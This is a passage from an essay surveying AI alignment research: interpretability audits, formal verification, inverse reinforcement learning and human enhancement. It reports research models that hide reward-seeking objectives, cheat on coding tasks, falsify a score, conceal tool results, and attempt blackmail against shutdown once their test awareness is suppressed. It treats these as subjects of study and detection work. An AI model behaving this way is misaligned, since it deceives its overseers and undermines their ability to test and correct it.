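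Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar result on a wider set of tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers could do about as well without them. In their informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the method to succeed, describe being misled by promising results several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

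*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 percent of the true features, which is possible because many different sets of parts can add up to nearly the same total. On data from real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values produced features about as easy to interpret as those of a fully trained one. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept described.

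Neel Nanda's DeepMind team, a leading group that did much of this work, no longer has the near-term goal of fully understanding a model, which is what MIRI wanted the developers of the first AGI to be able to do. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now works on problems where it can check success on today's models.

### What the Jacobian lens found

The Jacobian lens has produced some of the best recent results. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Marks and colleagues' approval-seeking model, at the point where the model starts its reply. They used ordinary prompts, such as a multiplication problem and a request for a banana bread recipe. The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They did not appear in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers used the logit lens instead.

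A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests. In one, a user asked for a program to check credit card numbers, and at the first word of the reply the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a clean version of the model, it showed words like "code" and "request". The suspicious words were already present when the model had only read documents about cheating, and later safety training reduced them but did not remove them.

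These differences are clear, but Gurnee and colleagues knew what they had planted and counted words they had picked in advance. An auditor would have to recognize "reward" and "bias" as important in a list dominated by words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The agent in *AuditBench* was poor at this step.

The lens also covers only part of what a network does. It finds concepts that fit into a single token, and the patterns it reads account for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations, beyond what random patterns would explain. Gurnee and colleagues report that with these patterns suppressed, models can still produce fluent text and do much routine inference, but their complex reasoning gets worse. They warn that a model could become so practiced at a misbehavior that the misbehavior no longer passes through the part the lens reads.

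### Planted flaws and natural ones

The way experimenters plant a flaw may make it easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small language models. They gave the models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Any difference in how well the tools worked would then come from how the quirk was trained into the model.

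On average, an investigator with an activation oracle identified the quirk about 41 percent of the time in models that had learned it directly. When the researchers used those models' answers to teach the quirk to new models, the rate fell to about 16 percent. It was about 11 percent with a more realistic method, in which they rewrote part of the model's original training data instead of adding a quirk at the end. They suspect that the usual method makes quirks easy to find partly because its training data are written in an unnatural style. The Jacobian lens also did worse on most of the harder models. Results also varied between quirks and between base models, so the ranking of training methods in one experiment did little to predict the ranking in the next.

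The models in this study have only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for Italian food is very different from deception. But unintended flaws could arise at any stage of training, and the researchers expect flaws that arise earlier to be even harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behavior from real conversations instead of planting flaws, and found its causes by experiment. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. An AI agent then read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the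 change would alter the behavior. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with agents from three AI companies, and it didn't change after another AI spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the evidence is found. A model trained to keep a word secret will often represent that word even when nothing in the conversation has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior, however, is usually in the conversation itself, where any reader can already see it.

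This test also has limits. The agents could read activations but not intervene on them, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Every behavior also had a cause that changing the prompt could reveal. A hidden goal that a model picked up by accident might not have such a cause, and it might not stand out as planted quirks do. Nobody has a collection of such goals to test tools on.

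Planted flaws are therefore more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. A method that misses a planted flaw will probably miss an equally subtle natural one. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that a method works, because it may have detected only traces of the planting.

### Reading a model's view of its user

For value learning, the developers would need to read the system's human model, in particular what it thinks its user wants and what it expects her to approve of. This is more specific than inspecting for misbehavior in general. Some evidence suggests they could read parts of this model. The DeepMind probes detected harmful intent in users' requests, which is a crude fact about what a person wants. "Reward" and "bias" in the model of Marks and colleagues seem to reflect its beliefs about what its raters like.

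Gurnee and colleagues also found that training a model as an assistant changes how it processes what a user says. In one prompt, the user says he has taken Tylenol and his pain is gone. If the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the lens gives "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the assistant is still processing his sentence. If it was a standard 1,000 milligrams, the lens gives "safe". For the model before this training, the lens gives "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts where the user mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also appeared earlier in the trained assistant.

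These words show how the assistant reacts to its user, but a value learner would have to represent much more. With the scheduling assistant, a lens might show "lunch" and "colleague", but not that the user would move her lunch to spare a colleague. To test whether a tool could read the full preference, experimenters would need a model whose beliefs about its user they knew in detail, and none of these studies had one.

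*AuditBench* comes closest, with a model whose flaw depends on who the user is. The model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find this flaw. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked, because it then invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

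### What is true and what a person would believe

Suppose developers want to ask a system whether a transit design is safe. They train a reporter, a component that reads the system's activations and answers questions in English, and check its answers on designs they understand well. A reporter could pass this check either by translating what the system has worked out or by predicting what a person would say after looking at the same design. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the second kind of reporter a human simulator. The two kinds disagree only where people would be mistaken, and those are the cases in which the developers need help.

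Ordinary mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people wrote answers to 1,000 test questions and got 30 wrong, a perfectly truthful reporter would match 970 of their answers, and a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with those answers would favor the simulator. Anthropic describes the same danger for training in general.

A value learner is especially prone to this problem because it is meant to represent what people think. In a system without human models, a reporter could not read an existing prediction of human opinion from the activations, though it might still learn to make one. This is some reason to avoid human models, at least until someone solves the problem.

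Anthropic suggests that when a model gives answers it believes, its activations may share a pattern that developers could recognize without knowing whether the answers are correct. Several groups have found patterns in activations that separate true statements from false ones. Anthropic wants to know how well such patterns work in models that have learned to give untrue answers. The honesty steering in *AuditBench* is a discouraging sign, because adding a pattern derived from pairs of honest and dishonest answers produced false confessions. That pattern may have captured how candid answers sound more than what the model believed.

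Asking a model about itself does not avoid the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behavior, and their predictions improved a lot. But a different model, trained on the same data about one of these models, predicted that model's behavior equally well. The models seem to have learned about their behavior from the examples, and the experiment gave no sign that they used information only they had access to.

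Anthropic proposes controlled experiments in which researchers know the right answers but train the model with a flawed signal, to see whether it learns the task or the flaws. One such experiment, from 2023, trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. The researchers could then check whether GPT-4 copied GPT-2's mistakes or did better than its teacher. The experiment shows how a model behaves when its supervisor makes the mistakes of a small language model, but people supervising a system smarter than they are may make different kinds of mistakes.

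### Help and manipulation

Garrabrant guessed in 2021 that 20 years of work might let overseers tell an AI's thinking about physics from its thinking about people, but not manipulation from legitimate modeling. He considered this the strongest reason to avoid human models. Overseers who forbid all modeling of people can leave a wide margin around it, but if they have to allow some, they must separate two kinds of thinking that look almost alike from the inside.

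Distinguishing a model's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people looks feasible so far. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of animals followed by a list of colors, color words took over the lens's readout after a single color. A tool that detects a change of subject this quickly could help keep a STEM system on its subject. But current models are not trying to hide what they are thinking about, and Garrabrant was talking about systems far beyond human ability. A check on subject matter would also have to cover the large share of model activity that the lens does not read.

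The evidence on telling help from manipulation is less direct but also fits his guess. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs nearly always included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it caused, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the connection explicitly for only 0.6 percent of the changes that altered the behavior. Telling help from manipulation also requires identifying this kind of connection, since the difference depends on what the system uses its knowledge of a person for.

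Single words can also mislead. The lens gave "manipulation" while a model was falsifying a performance score, but the word referred to file manipulation. In another case, a model quietly replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, and the lens gave "hiding" before the wrong result had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private. An alarm triggered by such words would have caught two cases of real concealment, but partly for the wrong reasons.

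Interventions can show causation, which reading alone does not, but even they would not settle Garrabrant's question. If the developers remove the scheduling assistant's knowledge that its user tends to accept the first time on a list, the order of its suggestions will change whether it was using that knowledge to steer her or to save her trouble.

Shah was much more hopeful about oversight. He agreed that it gets harder when the task comes close to manipulation, but he did not expect overseers to depend on looking inside the system. For him, oversight also included attempts to provoke bad behavior, checks on what the system would have done in other circumstances, and feedback on how it reached a result. The experimental results fit this view fairly well. The best tools in *AuditBench* work by provoking the model, linear probes are effective and need little compute, and Karvonen and colleagues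 could explain a great deal of natural behavior by changing prompts, for one or two dollars per investigation.

Behavioral checks, however, assume that a system acts in a test as it would elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues tested this assumption with a well-known scenario in which a model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, so an overseer relying on behavior alone would have put the rate at zero. But it often remarked that the situation was a test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words and reran the trials, the model mentioned a test in 3 percent of cases instead of 71 percent and attempted blackmail 13 times. It still refused in most trials, usually on ethical grounds.

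## Mathematical results: formal verification and theories of value

A model that recognizes tests may behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere. A mathematical proof would rule this out, because it covers every input within its scope, including those nobody tests. AI systems have recently made proofs much easier to produce, so formal methods may be the tool that requires the least waiting. But somebody still has to state the property to prove. When that property is about what people want, other mathematical results show that it can't be derived from evidence about their behavior without further assumptions.

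### Proofs about ordinary software

To verify a program formally, researchers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and prove that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists gives evidence about those lists and others like them, while a proof covers every possible list. But the specification has to be complete. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

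The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do with the machine. In 2009, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, proved that its C code always follows its specification. The proof rules out common kinds of error, such as buffer overflows. The group later proved that the specification implies several security properties, including confidentiality. It also extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translates the C code.

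The proof still depends on assumptions. By the group's count, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covers 7,500 lines of C. The group did not verify the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel, and a proof about binary code relies on the processor working as described. The seL4 project says the assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof itself. Users may also expect things of the kernel that nobody has stated or proved.

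Trustworthy Systems wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, with about 27 lines of proof for every verified line of C. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. In a later paper, the group put the cost of software verified to this standard at $200 to $400 per line. At that rate, a million-line program would cost $200 million to $400 million.

### Proofs about neural networks

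The designers of seL4 wrote their code with verification in mind. Nobody writes the weights of a neural network, so a verifier has to work with the network as it is. Researchers give the verifier a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it.

A network with two units shows why this is hard. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the network computes

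y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between −1 and 2, and the researchers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This isn't enough for the proof, although the claim is true. In fact, y is 0 when x is negative, rises with x from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. The range method fails because it combines the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other, and these occur at different values of x.

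A better method puts straight lines above and below each unit's output. Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most ⅔(x + 1), and ReLU(x − 1) is at least ⅔(x − 1). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that y is at most 4/3. A similar pair of lines shows that y is at least −1/3. The verifier can also split the range at 0 and 1. Within each piece, each unit either outputs zero or passes on its input, so the formula for y simplifies to 0, x or 1.

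| Method | Range it gives for y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? | Proves y ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each unit | −1 to 2 | No | No |
| Best straight lines | −1/3 to 4/3 | Yes | No |
| Splitting into cases | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

Splitting gives the exact answer, but each unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there may be more cases than atoms in the observable universe. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts its lines to get the tightest bounds it can, and splits cases when those bounds aren't tight enough. It won the 2026 edition of an annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

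The competition's networks range in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The largest network is an image classifier. Its inclusion doesn't mean any tool succeeded on it, since a tool that runs out of time scores zero. Many of the other networks are tiny. The collision-avoidance networks have 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The Llama model in *AuditBench* has 70 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the competition's largest network.

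The properties are also narrow. A typical problem is to determine whether slight changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the network's label for it. Other problems concern whether a controller keeps a physical system stable. The photograph problem assumes that the original label is right. Engineers use neural networks to label photographs because nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a stop sign", and nobody has one for "this plan is good for people" either.

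Computer rounding can undermine even these narrow proofs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny margin, so two tools could both count as right even when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The organizers tightened the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

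AI has begun to speed up this work too. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to make a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition. The team's older verifier came eleventh, though it entered fewer parts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Since nobody can verify a frontier model in this way, some researchers want to surround it with things they can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

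- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's environment works;
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the transit example, the world model would describe trains, streets and traffic. The specification might require that no junction exceeds its capacity on more than one day in a thousand. The AI that drew up the design could remain a black box, because the verifier would check the design, not the AI's reasoning.

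The guarantee depends on the quality of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though it need not be complete, and preferably to allow for more possibilities than can really occur. This is hard when the effects depend on what people do. Passengers will change their habits once the network opens, so a specification about crowding needs predictions of their behavior, and the world model would then contain a human model. The scheme is therefore compatible with a ban on human models only for tasks whose important effects don't depend on how people react.

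One objection is that nobody can write a good enough world model for the worst dangers. Engineers have equations for a power grid, but none for how a population responds to propaganda. A proof also doesn't show whether the world model has left something out. Developers can make the model more cautious by allowing for more possibilities, but the verifier will then reject more useful plans along with the harmful ones.

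The scheme also requires developers to use it, and recent experience on that point is discouraging. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, began *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only through a process others could verify. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would create a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

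In 2025, the program dropped its plan to develop specialized AI for the purpose. David Dalrymple, who then directed it, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, and canceled a second round of funding for uses such as energy grids and supply chains. The program had assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, and ARIA considers that assumption refuted. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

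ARIA now concentrates on protecting software from attack, with £22 million for eight projects. Formal methods have a good record in this area. Ammann recalls that in a program run by DARPA, the American military research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

ARIA made these changes because general AI arrived before the gatekeeper did, and none of the reasons it gives is a failure of the mathematics. Postponing value learning also depends on the tools arriving before powerful general AI.

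### What cheap proofs leave undone

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI model generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that a proof checker can read. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no gaps.

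OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) takes this to be the price of each solution and notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. In October, OpenAI followed up with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. These results don't settle whether such a theorem prover counts as a human-model-free system.

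Verifying a large program is a different kind of work from solving a famous problem, but ARIA is betting that AI will make it much cheaper too. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in every case.

If proofs took no effort, little work would remain on a famous mathematical problem. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the problem is, so a reader only has to confirm that the Lean file states that problem and not an easier one. For the scheduling assistant, getting the statement right is most of the work. Its developers might want a proof that it never proposes a time its user would object to after thinking it over. To write this in Lean, they have to define "would object after thinking it over", perhaps as a function that takes a proposed time and returns yes or no. This function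 is a human model. The proof would show that the assistant never proposes a time the function says the user would object to, but it would give no evidence that the function matches the user.

Ammann expects trust to shift in the same direction. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to rely on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, and will need to inspect those most carefully. Her plan still treats choosing specifications that the people affected would accept, such as how much risk to allow, as an open problem. ARIA has funded six teams of economists, lawyers, philosophers and others to work on such questions. The program aims for specifications that roughly match what the public would endorse on reflection, which is close to what an ambitious value learner would have to find out.

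### Why behavior does not separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants. They describe a person in two parts. Her reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. Her planner, p, turns that reward into behavior and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π. The three are related by

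p(R) = π,

and the observer has to work out R without knowing p.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has many solutions. The assistant's user keeps moving her lunch to spare her colleagues an early start. At least three accounts of her predict exactly this:

| Account of the user | Value of moving lunch | Value of starting early | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
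| Perfect planner with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Sparing her colleagues |
| Perfectly perverse planner with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Starting early |
| Fixed behavior with no reward | 0 | 0 | Always moves lunch | Nothing in particular |

The same trick works for every person and situation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p with reward −R behaves the same as p with reward R. In fact, any reward is compatible with the evidence, since the planner might ignore the reward.

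More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An AI acting on her behalf can't limit the damage by being careful either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

This makes Kumar and Garrabrant's flipped sign harder to deal with. Formal verification can catch a sign that differs from the specification, but if the developers derive the specification from behavior, that behavior doesn't show which sign is correct.

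Scientists often deal with ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this remedy, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both planner and reward. They argue that it fails, in three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behavior. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behavior, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
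2. Some absurd accounts come close to this minimum. The account on which a person values nothing and always does what she does is a program for her behavior plus a few lines.
3. A realistic account needs more information than the behavior contains, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic account would have to say by how much.

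A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore tend to choose an absurd one. It also can't use simplicity to tell R from −R, because the two programs differ by little more than a pair of minus signs. The first two steps amount to a proof for any reasonable programming language. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behavior.

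People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior, and say a value learner will need some too.

Existing methods already contain such assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and AI researchers use to infer preferences from choices. Both fields often use the same formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

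exp(Q/σ),

where Q is the option's value to the person and σ measures how random her choices are. If she chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time, the difference between their values, divided by σ, is about 1. The difference could be 1 with σ = 1, or 10 with σ = 10. It could also be −1 with σ = −1, which would describe someone who prefers coffee and tends to choose what she likes less. Researchers require σ to be positive, which is reasonable, but choices alone can't justify it.

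### Looking inside a person

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that seeing how someone reasons could reveal some of what her behavior doesn't. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her strong hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he is playing as if he does. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite rewards. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and be relying on his confidence.

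An observer who could read Alice's reasoning might be able to tell whether she wants to win the money or lose it. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half. If she wants to lose, she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half. This works only if the observer knows which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob. A whole-brain emulation would have the same problem, because a copy of Alice's brain would not show what each part represents.

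The framework also defines manipulation, which interpretability tools would need to distinguish serving a person from steering her. Under this definition, an AI overrides a person's reward if it puts her in a situation where her own behavior scores badly by that reward. A manipulative advertisement does this, unlike an informative one.

The definition has serious drawbacks. Only someone who already knows R can apply it. It also has no neutral point, so an AI that leaves a person's ordinary mistakes uncorrected counts as overriding her. And an AI that maximized R would have a reason to take decisions away from anyone less than perfectly rational, because its own choices could score higher on R. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination.

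### What remains ambiguous if people are roughly rational

Few researchers take the perverse planner seriously. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much a learner can infer if it assumes one of the standard models of human choice. In one model, people always choose the best option. In the others, they choose with some randomness but favor better options. With unlimited data, a correct model with randomness leaves little ambiguity about what a person prefers in the environment where the learner observed her.

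An inferred reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter always takes the same train and finds a seat half the time. Her choice depends on the average value of the trip, so it doesn't reveal whether she values every trip at 1, or values it at 2 with a seat and 0 without one, since both average 1. If the railway removes the seats, the trip is still worth 1 to her in the first case but nothing in the second. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models guarantees that an inferred reward will lead to good behavior in new environments. This matters a great deal for a powerful AI, which would change the environment itself.

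Skalse and Abate's results are worse if the learner's model is slightly wrong. Most models assume that people discount the future by a fixed proportion for each step of delay. If the learner gets this proportion even slightly wrong, the reward it infers can be almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to. Small errors in observing people's behavior can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate note that their proof of this last result uses people who hardly care what happens, and such people are probably rare.

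These results describe the worst case, and value learning can work much better in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Route planning suits the method well because roads change little from day to day and a bad recommendation does little harm.

Researchers have tried to reduce the remaining ambiguity by adding assumptions about how people choose. Skalse and Abate cite work that builds in known habits, such as the tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In one study they cite, a wrong model of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a learner should judge a person's rationality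 separately for each answer, since the same person may avoid a bias in one answer and fall for it in another. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who makes fewer serious mistakes over time. An observer that assumes nothing more about her can infer her favorite action in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. If the observer also assumes that her choices follow a formula like exp(Q/σ), the paper gives a bound on the error in the inferred reward that depends on how often she has been in each situation.

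*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proposes that the AI intervene instead of only watching. It shows that a user who gives too much weight to good news can look identical to an unbiased user in a slightly different environment, so an AI that only watches can't tell them apart. Intervening can help if the AI knows what kind of bias to look for. Without such an assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because their observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention.

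### Finding people's concepts in a machine's world model

Even a learner that knew what its user cares about would have to locate those things in its own world model. The user may care about her colleagues, but the model may consist of units quite different from people. This is one reason MIRI's theorists wanted "stable pointers to value". *Natural Latents* (2025) studies a more general problem, namely when a hidden quantity in one observer's model must have a counterpart in another's, if both models make the same predictions.

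The paper's answer is a pair of conditions, redundancy and independence. Suppose two printed tickets carry the same serial number, and each has its own random smudges. The number satisfies the redundancy condition because anyone can read it from either ticket alone. It also satisfies the independence condition, since once someone knows the number, one ticket gives no further information about the other. The serial number is therefore a natural latent, and any two observers who use such quantities can translate between them.

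Many quantities fail these conditions. Two slightly inaccurate thermometers in a room give related readings, but neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is not an exact natural latent of the two readings. With thousands of thermometers, either half would give nearly the same average, and the temperature would nearly satisfy both conditions. *Natural Latents* says the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, like this one.

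If "colleague" or "lunch" is a natural latent, a value learner might find it without copying the way people think, and researchers could develop the theory on data unrelated to people. But the theory doesn't guarantee that what a person wants is a natural latent. For that, different samples of evidence about her would have to support the same values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. If different halves of a survey support different answers, her values may not be a natural latent.

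### What data and time can settle

More work would help with many of these problems. AI is already reducing the effort needed to produce proofs, and verifiers may eventually handle larger networks, though splitting the problem into cases could remain too slow for the largest. Engineers can make a proof rely on fewer assumptions, as they did when they extended the seL4 proof to binary code. Better measurements improve world models of physical systems.

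More data would also resolve some of the ambiguity about people. If the commuter sometimes takes trains with fewer free seats, her choices will show whether she cares about sitting down. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 proof that observing someone in several environments can narrow down her reward. Psychologists can also measure how steeply people discount the future, which makes the assumed models less wrong. All of this involves studying people, so human researchers would have to do it during a period without human models.

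No amount of data can distinguish R from −R. Someone has to assume that people generally pursue what they value, but hardly anyone would object to this, so developers don't need to wait before assuming it. The difficult assumptions concern particular cases. Suppose the user moves her lunch every day and is tired every afternoon. Data on what she does when she is rested, what she says when asked, and what she says a year later can't show which of these to treat as her preference and which as a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a reward learned from many people's judgments depends on how the learner combines them, and this too requires a choice about how much each person's wishes count.

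More time could improve such choices, but it would not remove the need to make them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk. When the experimenters presented arguments for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. A value learner observing them would have to count either their first answer or their second, and waiting longer would only add a third to choose from.

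## Biomedical evidence on human enhancement

More data can't settle which of a person's conflicting choices and answers count as her values, so someone has to decide. More capable people might decide better, and they might also work out the theory that a value learner needs, or at least recognize bad proposals. But the biomedical evidence gives little hope that such people will exist soon. Embryo selection, the one genetic method already on sale, might add a few IQ points to children who could start doing research around 2050. Other methods might achieve more, but nobody has yet made them work for this purpose.

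### The case for more capable researchers

The best-known advocates of enhancement are Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the case on the website of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It. They think that the alignment problem can be solved, but that people judge their own ideas so badly that confidence in a solution is weak evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold or only thought they did. In most fields, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to kill everyone.

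Yudkowsky and Soares hope that human enhancement could produce people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalizing, and might come to expect an idea to work only when it does. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and recommend it as one of several that deserve investment.

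In a post quoted under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky says he no longer believes that this civilization would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, waiting won't help unless people change too. Soares argues, as MIRI reports it, that regulators would struggle to tell when AGI research had become safe to resume, while enhancement and brain emulation carry much lower risks and have clearer criteria for success.

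But smarter people would also build AI faster, a problem Nick Bostrom considered in *Superintelligence* (2014). If enhancement sped up all research equally, AGI would arrive sooner, with about as much safety work done as before. Bostrom thought enhancement would probably help safety research more than AI development. AI developers can partly make up for a lack of insight with trial and error and faster hardware, but controlling a superintelligence requires foresight because there may be no second attempt. He also thought more able people might be more likely to see the danger. On balance, he favored enhancement.

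He compares how much each field would benefit from greater ability. The outcome also depends on which field enhanced people choose to work in, and AI companies can pay far more than safety nonprofits.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a shorter argument, based on a test that Bostrom helped to devise. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. The weak point is the claim about less intelligent people. A population with less talent for mathematics and engineering might never build AGI at all.

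### How much embryo selection can add

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA.

The expected gain in IQ over an average embryo is

gain = m(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

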